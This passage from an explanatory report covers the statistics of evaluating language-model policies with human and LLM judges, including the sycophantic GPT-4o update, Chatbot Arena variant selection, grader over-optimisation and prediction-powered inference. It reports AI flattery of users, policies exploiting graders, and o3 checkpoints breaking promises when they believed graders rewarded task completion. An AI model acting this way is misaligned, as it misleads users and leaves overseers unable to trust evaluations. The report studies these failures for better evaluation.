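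A team can still estimate progress over several versions by adding up the differences between consecutive ones. If the second version is 50 Elo points better than the first, and the third is 50 points better than the second, the third should be 100 points better than the first. However, each difference adds its own error to the total. When the win rate is near 50%, a difference measured with 390 comparisons has a margin of error of about 34 Elo points, so the sum of four such differences has a margin of about 69.

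Linking also assumes that the versions have a consistent ranking, which they may not. Suppose a policy moves from version A to B to C, and the experts fall into three equal groups. One group ranks them C, B, A, another B, A, C, and the last A, C, B. Two thirds of the experts prefer B to A, and two thirds prefer C to B, so each step looks like a gain of 120 Elo points. But two thirds also prefer A to C, so a team that then returned to version A would record another 120 points, for a total gain of 360 points with the same policy it started with.

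Occasional comparisons with an old baseline would expose such a cycle. They also catch faults that have spread to both the policy and its recent baseline, like the false assurance in the earlier example.

The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test with AI judges, and its scores stopped being comparable within months. In January 2026, its only judge was Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 led with an Elo score of 1428, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June, it switched to a panel of three judges and reset the scale so that professionals' deliverables scored about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* later fixed the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a score of 1600, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866. The difference between 1428 and 1866 can't be read as progress, because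 the judges and the scale had both changed.

A new baseline can't separate models that are nearly equal either. The top three on that leaderboard are within ten points of one another. A ten-point gap corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%, which would take about 9,500 independent comparisons to detect.

Artificial Analysis has also had to weigh stability against relevance in its main index. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.2* (2026), it explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out. It then dropped a science test on which models had reached the ceiling. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026), it removed its GDPval test from the index and introduced a separate Progress Index to follow models over time on one continuous scale. A team that trains its own policy could similarly use most of its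 human comparisons on a recent baseline and a few on an old one that never changes.

### Using harder prompts

A team can also keep the baseline and change the prompts. Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length by leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates declined steadily as tasks got longer.

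A model with a high average score on an existing test may still have room to improve on some parts of it. The Decoder (2025) reported in *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* that, in the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on slide presentations but only 14% on plain text. A team could collect more comparisons on the kinds of task its policy still loses and fewer on those it nearly always wins.

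The drawback is that a win rate on hard prompts no longer describes ordinary use. A policy could improve on difficult contracts while getting worse at the simple letters that most users ask for. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a benchmark that shows how far the choice of tasks can shift. The best model scores 12%, which leaves a lot of room for progress. But the benchmark focuses on fields where Kan, Megalaa and Patel expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out others, including government, real estate and insurance. A low score on it is little evidence of whether GDPval's administrative tasks have become easy.

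### When experts want different things

The calculation that raised 780 comparisons to 1,900 assumes that every disagreement is a mistake by one of the judges, but often neither is wrong. GDPval's judges considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 was particularly good at layout, and GPT-5 at following instructions and calculating correctly. Two accountants could agree on every fact about two spreadsheets and still choose differently, because one cares more about clear presentation and the other about an extra check of the totals.

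Judges can also interpret an unclear request differently. If a manager asks for a "short summary" without saying who will read it, one judge may reasonably want half a page and another three pages. Experts considered about 8% of GDPval's public tasks underspecified.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether experts disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different priorities. If all experts want the same thing but each makes a mistake on 18% of pairs, the agreement rate is about 71%. The rate is the same if nobody makes mistakes but, on every pair, 18% of experts have different priorities and prefer the other output.

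A team could tell the two cases apart by showing some experts the same pair again after a few weeks. In the first case, an expert would repeat their verdict only about 71% of the time, provided the mistakes are random. In the second, they would always repeat it. Asking experts for written reasons also helps, because an expert who overlooked a wrong total will usually change their verdict when shown the error, while one who wanted a shorter report will not.

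More time, better reference material or a second opinion can reduce experts' mistakes, but they won't make people with different needs want the same output. If the disagreement is legitimate, the experts' vote is what the team wants to measure, and about 780 comparisons are enough to tell 55% from 50%.

Patwardhan and colleagues also took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and asked other experts how serious the failure was. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better, which is close to the 24% expected from the agreement rate and GPT-5's win rate of 39%. The experts rated the work bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. Roughly 3% of all ratings were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's.

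A win rate counts all of these losses equally. A policy could gain several points by making its acceptable work slightly more polished, even as its dangerous mistakes doubled from 3% to 6% of losses. Asking judges how serious each loss is adds little time to an hour-long comparison, and it separates matters of taste from failures that hardly any expert would accept.

When experts legitimately differ, the result also depends on which experts the team asks. Suppose that 70% of hospital doctors prefer a new policy's detailed answers, but only 40% of family doctors do. With equal numbers of each, the policy wins 55% of comparisons. If 80% of the judges are family doctors, it wins 46%. Extra comparisons with the same mix of judges would only make either figure more precise. The team has to recruit judges in the same proportions as the policy's future users, or report the two groups separately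 and decide whose preference should count.

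## Deployed products: when the measures looked good and the model was worse

A company with a popular chatbot can give a new version to a small share of its users and count how often they approve of the answers, so it doesn't need to recruit judges who resemble them. OpenAI did this before an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, and the results were good. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw the update because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

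### The GPT-4o update

The model was GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default at the time. OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, combines the promising ones in a single model, and then evaluates that model for release, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals with different weights, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict these ratings.

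Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's total reward by 0.05, and each of three changes raises the reward for flattery by 0.03. If 10% of the reference model's answers are flattering and $\beta = 0.01$, the formula for the best policy gives these results.

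| Changes included | Net reward for flattery | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0.07% |
| One | −0.02 | 1.5% |
| Two | +0.01 | 23% |
| Three | +0.04 | 86% |

A team that tested each change separately would find flattery in 1.5% of answers every time and could easily overlook it.

Before release, OpenAI ran the combined model on fixed sets of test prompts and checked its safety. Internal experts also spent time talking to it, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their ratings and behaviour. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the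 users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test had preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three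 employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

### Why the users' verdict misled OpenAI

Two kinds of human evidence disagreed, and the larger, more quantitative one was wrong about what mattered. The error probably didn't come from having too few ratings. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, so a test on one user in a thousand would have covered 500,000 people. OpenAI has not disclosed the test's actual size or results.

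A more likely cause is that the test wasn't independent of training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in A/B tests, and it also used such ratings as a reward for this update. Even if the test ratings were new and came from different people, they would share any bias in the ratings used as a reward.

The users were also judging answers to their own questions. Lambert quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A person who asks whether their business plan is good has a stake in the reply that an outside rater lacks. This may be why the raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' laboratory study, who compared answers to a fixed set of questions, showed no average preference for flattery.

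Another problem was that the A/B test compared the new version with the current one, which was already sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. If users prefer each slightly more flattering version to the one before, a series of favourable A/B tests can make a model much more flattering than it was at the start.

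It is less clear that the average user was unhappy with HH. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and when the company released the less validating GPT-5 in August, some people said they had lost a friend. The judgement that HH was worse rests partly on OpenAI's published principles against sycophancy, and on concern about what constant validation does to people over time. The expert testers knew those principles and were looking for departures from them, which users clicking a thumbs up were not doing. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

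User metrics remained important afterwards. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### When an impression should block a release

It was not obvious that OpenAI should have listened to its testers. Lambert points out that models that feel odd are common, and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them or whether anything is. Many programmers considered Claude 3.7 worse than its predecessor because of its strange habits, but the problems were minor. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, nearly all of them favourable. He also asks whether the withdrawn model might have been a better assistant for most purposes and unsuitable only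 for personal reflection and debate.

Suppose a company prepares 20 updates, two of which are bad, and its testers feel uneasy about both bad ones and six of the good ones. If the company blocks every update that makes testers uneasy, it stops the two bad updates but also six good ones. If it ignores their unease whenever its other measures look good, it may release both bad updates.

A better rule would be to test for the problem whenever testers report a bad impression. If they found the model "too eager to validate the user", the company could ask it for an opinion on the same essay twice, with the user claiming to love it once and to hate it once, and count how often the model agrees both times. If such a test catches 90% of bad updates and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, running it on the eight suspect updates would stop 1.8 bad ones and 0.6 good ones on average. "Slightly off" is harder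 to test, so for a complaint like that the company could delay the release for a few days while the testers collect examples, or give the model only to volunteers.

OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planning an optional early trial for some updates, and giving hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, including problems with personality, on the basis of qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It did not specify how many testers must object or how strongly, so it will have to use judgement to avoid blocking releases over false alarms.

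In a less serious case, people noticed a problem that no drop in an evaluation score had pointed to. Users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed it mentioning goblins asked colleagues to count the mentions. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch. Later counts showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The reward for that personality scored outputs with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, and the habit had spread to conversations without the personality. The first count hadn't looked alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had begun training, so GPT-5.5 had the habit too.

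### Public votes as a target

Human votes can also become a target without being part of the reward, if developers use scores based on those votes to choose which model to release. A high place on the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a public voting website, came to bring a lot of publicity. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, in a post reproduced on programmer Simon Willison's blog.

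The Llama 4 entry was not the version that Meta had released for download. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the site's operators that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, and The Decoder (2025) described its answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AI News reported that when the operators scored the released version, it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental".

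Voters genuinely preferred the customised model's answers, but their votes couldn't show that the different model people could download was equally good, or that the qualities that won votes would be useful at work.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million head-to-head comparisons on Chatbot Arena and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4. The site let some developers test variants anonymously and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor whose models also appear on the leaderboard.

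Publishing only the highest of many scores favours lucky variants, just as picking the best of many checkpoints favours lucky checkpoints. Singh and colleagues simulated the size of the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. When they submitted real models, two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. With margins of error of about 21 points each, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in four. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce.

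The operators of Arena, as the site is now called, dispute much of this. They say that any developer may test variants if there is capacity. They calculate that choosing the best of 50 identical models after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. They also promised that if a developer has tested more than ten variants in parallel, they will mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes come in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they object that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between variants. They argue that finding the variant people like best is part of what a benchmark is for.

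Arena is right about luck, but fresh votes don't remove differences in how much variants appeal to voters for reasons other than quality. Suppose that 27 variants differ independently in quality, in style that voters overvalue, and in luck, with standard deviations of 10, 15 and 6 points respectively. The total standard deviation is $\sqrt{10^2+15^2+6^2} = 19$ points. The best of 27 normal draws lies about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner leads the average variant by about 38 points.

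| Source of the difference | Standard deviation | Part of the winner's lead | After many fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 10 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Style that voters overvalue | 15 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Luck | 6 | 3.8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **19** | **38.0** | **34.2** |

Most of the lead remains in fresh votes, although less than a third of it comes from better quality. This is best-of-$n$ selection again, with whole models in place of single outputs and voters in place of the reward model. Quality still improves here, as it did in the theory when errors were independent. It would fall if the style that wins votes also made answers worse, for example by adding padding or false confidence.

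Choosing among 27 variants optimizes for Arena votes fairly weakly, and training on the votes does so much more strongly. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that this benchmark uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with real voters.

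The deeper disagreement is about what votes are for. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if early testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That is true by definition if the aim is to please voters, but if votes stand in for something else, such as correct answers or good advice, they are a proxy reward that a developer can over-optimise.

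### Adjusting votes for style

The operators had already tried to separate the two. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula behind the rankings. With length as the only feature, the probability that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

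where $\beta$ is a model's strength and $\gamma$ the advantage of a longer answer. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give $z = 0.02$, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. Fitting $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together estimates how strong each model would be if both answers were equally long. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Length mattered far more than formatting.

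LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how the site's operators added tone and emoji count to the ranking formula as controls in April 2025. The experimental Llama 4 model then dropped in the ranking. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of contests, while emoji count had almost no effect of its own once the formula included tone.

Both analyses use ordinary votes rather than experiments, so controlling for length may also remove some of the credit an answer deserves for a useful worked explanation. The method corrects only for features that somebody has thought to count. It does not adjust for convincing false claims, and a developer who wants a high adjusted score still has an incentive to find whatever else voters overvalue.

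### Behaviour under evaluation and in use

All of these measures assume that a policy behaves in use as it does when people evaluate it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a run without safety training and fine-tuned them on invented documents about what graders reward. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. If a deployed policy also adapted its behaviour to what it believed graders rewarded, and could recognise an evaluation, its good behaviour under human evaluation would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it expects no grade.

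### The limits of case reports

Only a handful of these cases are public, and they became public because something went visibly wrong. Companies have little reason to write about an update that worried expert testers, did well in an A/B test, and turned out fine. The GPT-4o case shows that a large user test can mislead, but not how often that happens or whether expert impressions are right more often than user ratings.

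Most of the account also comes from the company concerned. OpenAI called its explanation of the flattery an "early assessment", and it has not published an experiment that retrains the model without the thumbs reward. The disagreement over whether testers had named sycophancy became public only because employees, some of them anonymous, spoke to reporters. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing such failures, along with six reports, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The scheme should make more cases known, though OpenAI still investigates its own models and writes the reports.

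## Trials of ways to use few human judgements during training

OpenAI's testers tried the flattering version of GPT-4o after its training was over, so the company could only release it or hold it back. If people judge outputs during a run, the team can still stop, correct the grader and carry on. Expert judgements are expensive, so it is useful to know how few a run needs. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, but used a stronger model in place of the human expert.

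### Stopping to correct the grader

Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a research project in AI alignment. Each policy's training grader was built from the same model as the policy, so it was no more capable than the policy. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert on the stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on the plans. The expert model wrote a detailed critique of an output and then scored it from 0 to 100.

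One version of the method changes only the grader's instructions:

1. The current policy writes new outputs, and the expert model critiques and scores them.
2. A strong model reads ten of these critiques beside the grader's own attempts and writes a rubric that should bring the grader closer to the expert. It repeats this 10 or 20 times.
3. The three rubrics that best reproduce the expert's preferences on 800 to 960 other outputs become the new grader.
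4. The policy trains against this grader for 50 updates.
5. The expert model scores 100 fresh outputs. If the average has fallen by less than one standard deviation since the last check, training continues for another 50 updates. If it has fallen further, the process returns to step 1.

The other version fine-tunes the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. These graders remained more reliable during training, so Ye and Benton dropped the check and updated the graders at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 training updates. As a result, the study never tested the stopping rule with its best graders.

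For comparison, they trained each policy directly on the expert model's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. The table gives each method's result as a share of this full gain, along with its saving in expert judgements.

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never corrected | 8% | 39% |
| Corrected through rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
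| Fine-tuned on smaller samples | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the largest samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with twice as many as in the row above |

The figures for the uncorrected grader are generous, because Ye and Benton had the expert model check the policies trained with that grader every 50 to 100 updates and used the last checkpoint before the expert model's score fell. A team without such checks would probably have trained past that point.

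Correcting the grader through rubrics clearly helped with stories, where the gain rose from about 3 points to 14, but not with research plans, where the uncorrected grader did slightly better. For stories, nearly all the benefit came before the second correction. Once a policy had trained against a grader for a while, new instructions did little to restore the grader's accuracy, and the grader soon gave almost every story a high grade. Fine-tuning the grader worked much better, but it needed thousands of critiques at the start, because training on a small number made its grades match the expert's less closely than before.

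The savings also start from a very large number of judgements. The rubric version for stories used about 3,000 expert judgements, so direct training must have used roughly 150,000, and a twentieth of that is 7,500. If a person took 15 minutes to read and criticise each story, 7,500 judgements would take about 1,900 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work.

### What the expert judgements were spent on

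The rubric version used most of its expert judgements to check for over-optimisation and to choose between candidate rubrics. Each rubric was based on only ten critiques, while each check used 100 scores and each choice between rubrics could use 800 or more.

Ye and Benton tried to get more out of the feedback by choosing which outputs to show the rubric writer. From a pool of about 100, they picked either the outputs on which the grader's repeated grades varied most or those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. Neither method produced better graders than random choice. Two rubrics written from the same outputs differed more in quality than the selection methods did. Choosing by disagreement also doesn't save any scoring, because the expert has to score the whole pool to find the disagreements.

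Asking the expert for reasons was more useful. A grader trained only on the expert's scores was over-optimised within 200 updates of each correction, although it had as much data as the best fine-tuned grader. Graders trained only on the critiques did as well as those trained on both critiques and scores. An expert who has already spent 15 minutes on a story should therefore write down what is wrong with it.

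Instead of running the checks, a team could measure only how well the grader's preferences match the expert's. Ye and Benton found that a clean measurement takes about 1,000 judged outputs. A better match usually meant better training, but the expert's score sometimes fell while the match was still positive. Their formula for predicting the score from the match nearly always predicted an improvement, even when the score was falling.

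Checks matter because over-optimisation was hard to reverse. An alternative to repairing the policy is to retrain it from the beginning with a better grader. Ye and Benton tried this on the story policy, using three graders from different stages of an earlier run. The second and third graders recovered the full gain, but the first, which had learned only from the starting model's outputs, did not. All three matched the expert about equally well on outputs close to the starting model's, so a validation test before training would not have identified the two that recovered the full gain.

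The stopping rule could be better. If "one standard deviation" refers to the uncertainty in the difference between two averages, a policy that hasn't changed will fail about 16% of checks by chance. If it refers to the spread of individual scores, the rule will catch only a very large drop. Under either reading, five successive falls of half a standard deviation would not stop the run, because the rule compares each checkpoint only with the previous one. Also comparing the policy with its best earlier checkpoint would catch a slow decline.

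The larger doubt is whether these results would hold with people. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges that had learned a stronger model's reasoning produced a policy that deceived the stronger model too. Ye and Benton's fine-tuned graders also learned the expert's reasoning, and the same expert measured their success. A policy that had learned to exploit errors in the expert's judgement would therefore have appeared to recover the full gain. Ye and Benton also tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and over-optimisation began at considerably different points in different runs.

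### Correcting a large automated sample with a small human one

A set of 100 human comparisons can reveal a collapse but not a modest change, because it reliably detects only win rates of about 64% or more. An LLM judge can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, but its judgements are biased. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that uses a small human sample to estimate that bias and subtract it.

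Suppose that a judge compares $N$ pairs of outputs alone, and that people and the judge both compare another $n$ pairs. Let $j_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers the new policy's output in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ record the person's choice in the same way. The estimated human win rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge only}} j_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} (h_i - j_i)$$

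In an invented example, people and the judge both compare 400 randomly chosen pairs.

| | Judge prefers new policy | Judge prefers old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers new policy | 176 | 32 |
| Person prefers old policy | 68 | 124 |

People prefer the new policy in 52% of these pairs and the judge picks it in 61%, so the judge overestimates its win rate by 9 points. On 5,000 other pairs, the judge gives the new policy a win rate of 62%. Subtracting the 9 points gives a corrected estimate of 53%.

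The correction removes the bias, but it has its own sampling error. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(j)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-j)}{n}$$

which gives a margin of error of 5.0 points. The 400 human verdicts alone have a margin of 4.9 points, so adding 5,000 automated verdicts has made the estimate slightly worse. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the corrected estimate a weight $\lambda$ and the plain human average a weight $1-\lambda$. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight as

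$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(h,j)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(j)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is 0.48, the estimate is 52.5%, and the margin of error falls to 4.3 points. About 520 human verdicts alone would give the same precision, so the 5,000 automated verdicts substitute for roughly 120 human ones.

### The limit on the saving

However many pairs the judge compares, the human sample can count for at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

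times its actual size, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples of yes-or-no verdicts. If the policy wins half its comparisons and the judge errs equally often in both directions, $\rho$ is $2A-1$, where $A$ is the agreement rate.

| Agreement between judge and people | Most that 400 human verdicts can be worth |
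|---|---|
| 66% | 450 |
| 75% | 530 |
| 82% | 680 |
| 90% | 1,110 |
| 95% | 2,110 |

A team whose automated grader had the 66% agreement of GDPval's would save very few human judgements. Noise in human verdicts also limits how much any judge can add, since even a perfect one would match individual GDPval experts only about 82% of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that, in live rankings, a team that lets its rate of human comparisons shrink towards zero can no longer estimate win rates with the usual precision, however good its judge is.

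Dorner and colleagues' main result is that if a model's true score is at least as high as the judge's rate of agreement with the truth, and that rate is at least 50%, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. Adding the judge's scores then helps at most as much as doubling the number of human judgements.

If a policy answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly, the judge at best catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and each human verdict combined with the judge's grades is worth 1.8 human verdicts alone. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time but would add nothing. A judge that rejected a random 10% of answers would save no human labels either, even though it would report the correct average score of 90% and agree with the truth 82% of the time.

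Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two public benchmarks. When GPT-4 judged chat models on MT-Bench, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor was often much lower and exceeded two only when a leading model judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below two for the strongest models.

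The maximum is higher when judging is easier than doing the task, rising from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. The theorem also doesn't cover comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints, because the win rate is then close to 50% and a decent judge's agreement rate is higher than that. The limits in the table apply instead, but they are still below two at the agreement rates typical of difficult work.

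A team also has to measure the correction again at every checkpoint it wants to assess. Suppose the policy learns to exploit the judge, so that its win rate rises from 62% to 68% according to the judge but stays at 53% according to people. Subtracting the old 9 points would give 59% and falsely show an improvement. The team must also keep the human verdicts it uses for the correction out of the judge's training. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the same data are used to train the judge and estimate its errors, the errors look too small and the margin of error is too narrow. In Ye and Benton's loop, outputs from earlier checks could go into later grading prompts, so a team using the loop would need new outputs for each estimate.

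*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs, and notes that researchers who count automated verdicts as human ones will collect too few.

### Testing whether a judge can replace people

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether an LLM judge can completely take over some checks from people. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It measures whether the judge matches the rest of the group about as well as one of the people does.

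The test leaves out each person in turn. For person $k$, let $\rho^f_k$ be the share of items on which the LLM matches the remaining people at least as well as person $k$ does. Let $\rho^h_k$ be the share on which person $k$ matches them at least as well as the LLM does. The LLM beats person $k$ if the data show, beyond what chance would explain, that

$$\rho^f_k > \rho^h_k - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of automated verdicts. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. After a correction for running several tests at once, the LLM passes if it beats at least half the people.

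Suppose three experts judge 100 items. The LLM matches the second and third experts at least as well as the first expert does on 80 items, and the first expert matches them at least as well as the LLM does on 85. The LLM is 5 percentage points behind, which is within the allowance of 20. With 100 items this result is statistically significant, so the LLM counts as beating the first expert. If it also beats the second expert but not the third, it passes with two out of three. The allowance is large enough that an LLM can pass while being measurably worse than the experts, so a team deciding on a release could choose a smaller one.

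Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompting. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare pairs of chatbot conversations. Of the ten tasks, this is the closest to human evaluation of a policy.

Those models date from 2024, but newer ones still fail often. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 20 datasets with a version of the test that doesn't require the same people to judge every item. It repeatedly draws three human verdicts per item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks whether agreement corrected for chance falls too far. By default, disagreement may rise by up to a tenth. If the human agreement score is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, and the score with the LLM included must be reliably above 0.56. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset,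 or 95 with the best prompt for each. Success depended mainly on the task, and about 100 items were often enough to decide whether a model passed.

Both tests compare the judge with the human raters a team has available, so a judge that shares their weaknesses will pass. A team that wants to rely on a judge throughout a training run should also repeat the test on later checkpoints and avoid using the judge in the reward.

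### Finding faults and estimating rates

Finding a grader's mistakes requires a different sample from estimating how common they are. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. The benchmark measures how often AI agents take a planted shortcut when they work on machine learning problems. Two LLM judges reviewed 1,258 runs and agreed on 93.6% of them. People then labelled 31 runs, which Prasad and colleagues had chosen to focus on difficult cases, especially those where the judges disagreed.

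Excluding unclear cases, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. When the two judges agreed with each other, the human label matched their verdict in 18 of 23 cases. Most of the 1,258 runs were probably easier to judge, so the judges' overall accuracy is likely higher than the 76% found here. For this reason, Prasad and colleagues call the check a targeted audit, not an unbiased estimate. It was still useful because it found five cases where a person disagreed with a verdict both judges shared.

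An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Two judges disagree on 60 of 1,000 outputs. The main judge is wrong on half of those 60 and on 5% of the other 940, so it is wrong on 77 outputs, or 7.7%. People have time to check 60 outputs.

| Outputs checked | Mistakes found, on average | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 at random | about 5 | 7.7% |
| 50 with disagreement, 10 without | about 26 | 43% |

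The targeted sample finds five times as many mistakes to learn from, but its error rate is more than five times the rate across all outputs. Weighting each group by its share of all outputs fixes this in principle: 6% × 50% + 94% × 5% = 7.7%. But ten outputs are too few to measure a 5% error rate, because about 60% of the time they would contain no mistakes.

With better planning, one sample can serve both purposes. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), an LLM judge rates every output and people rate a random subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of output where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. The team sets the chance of selection for each kind in advance, so it can weight the results and get a valid estimate even if the judge is bad. The estimate isn't valid if someone picks interesting cases by hand.

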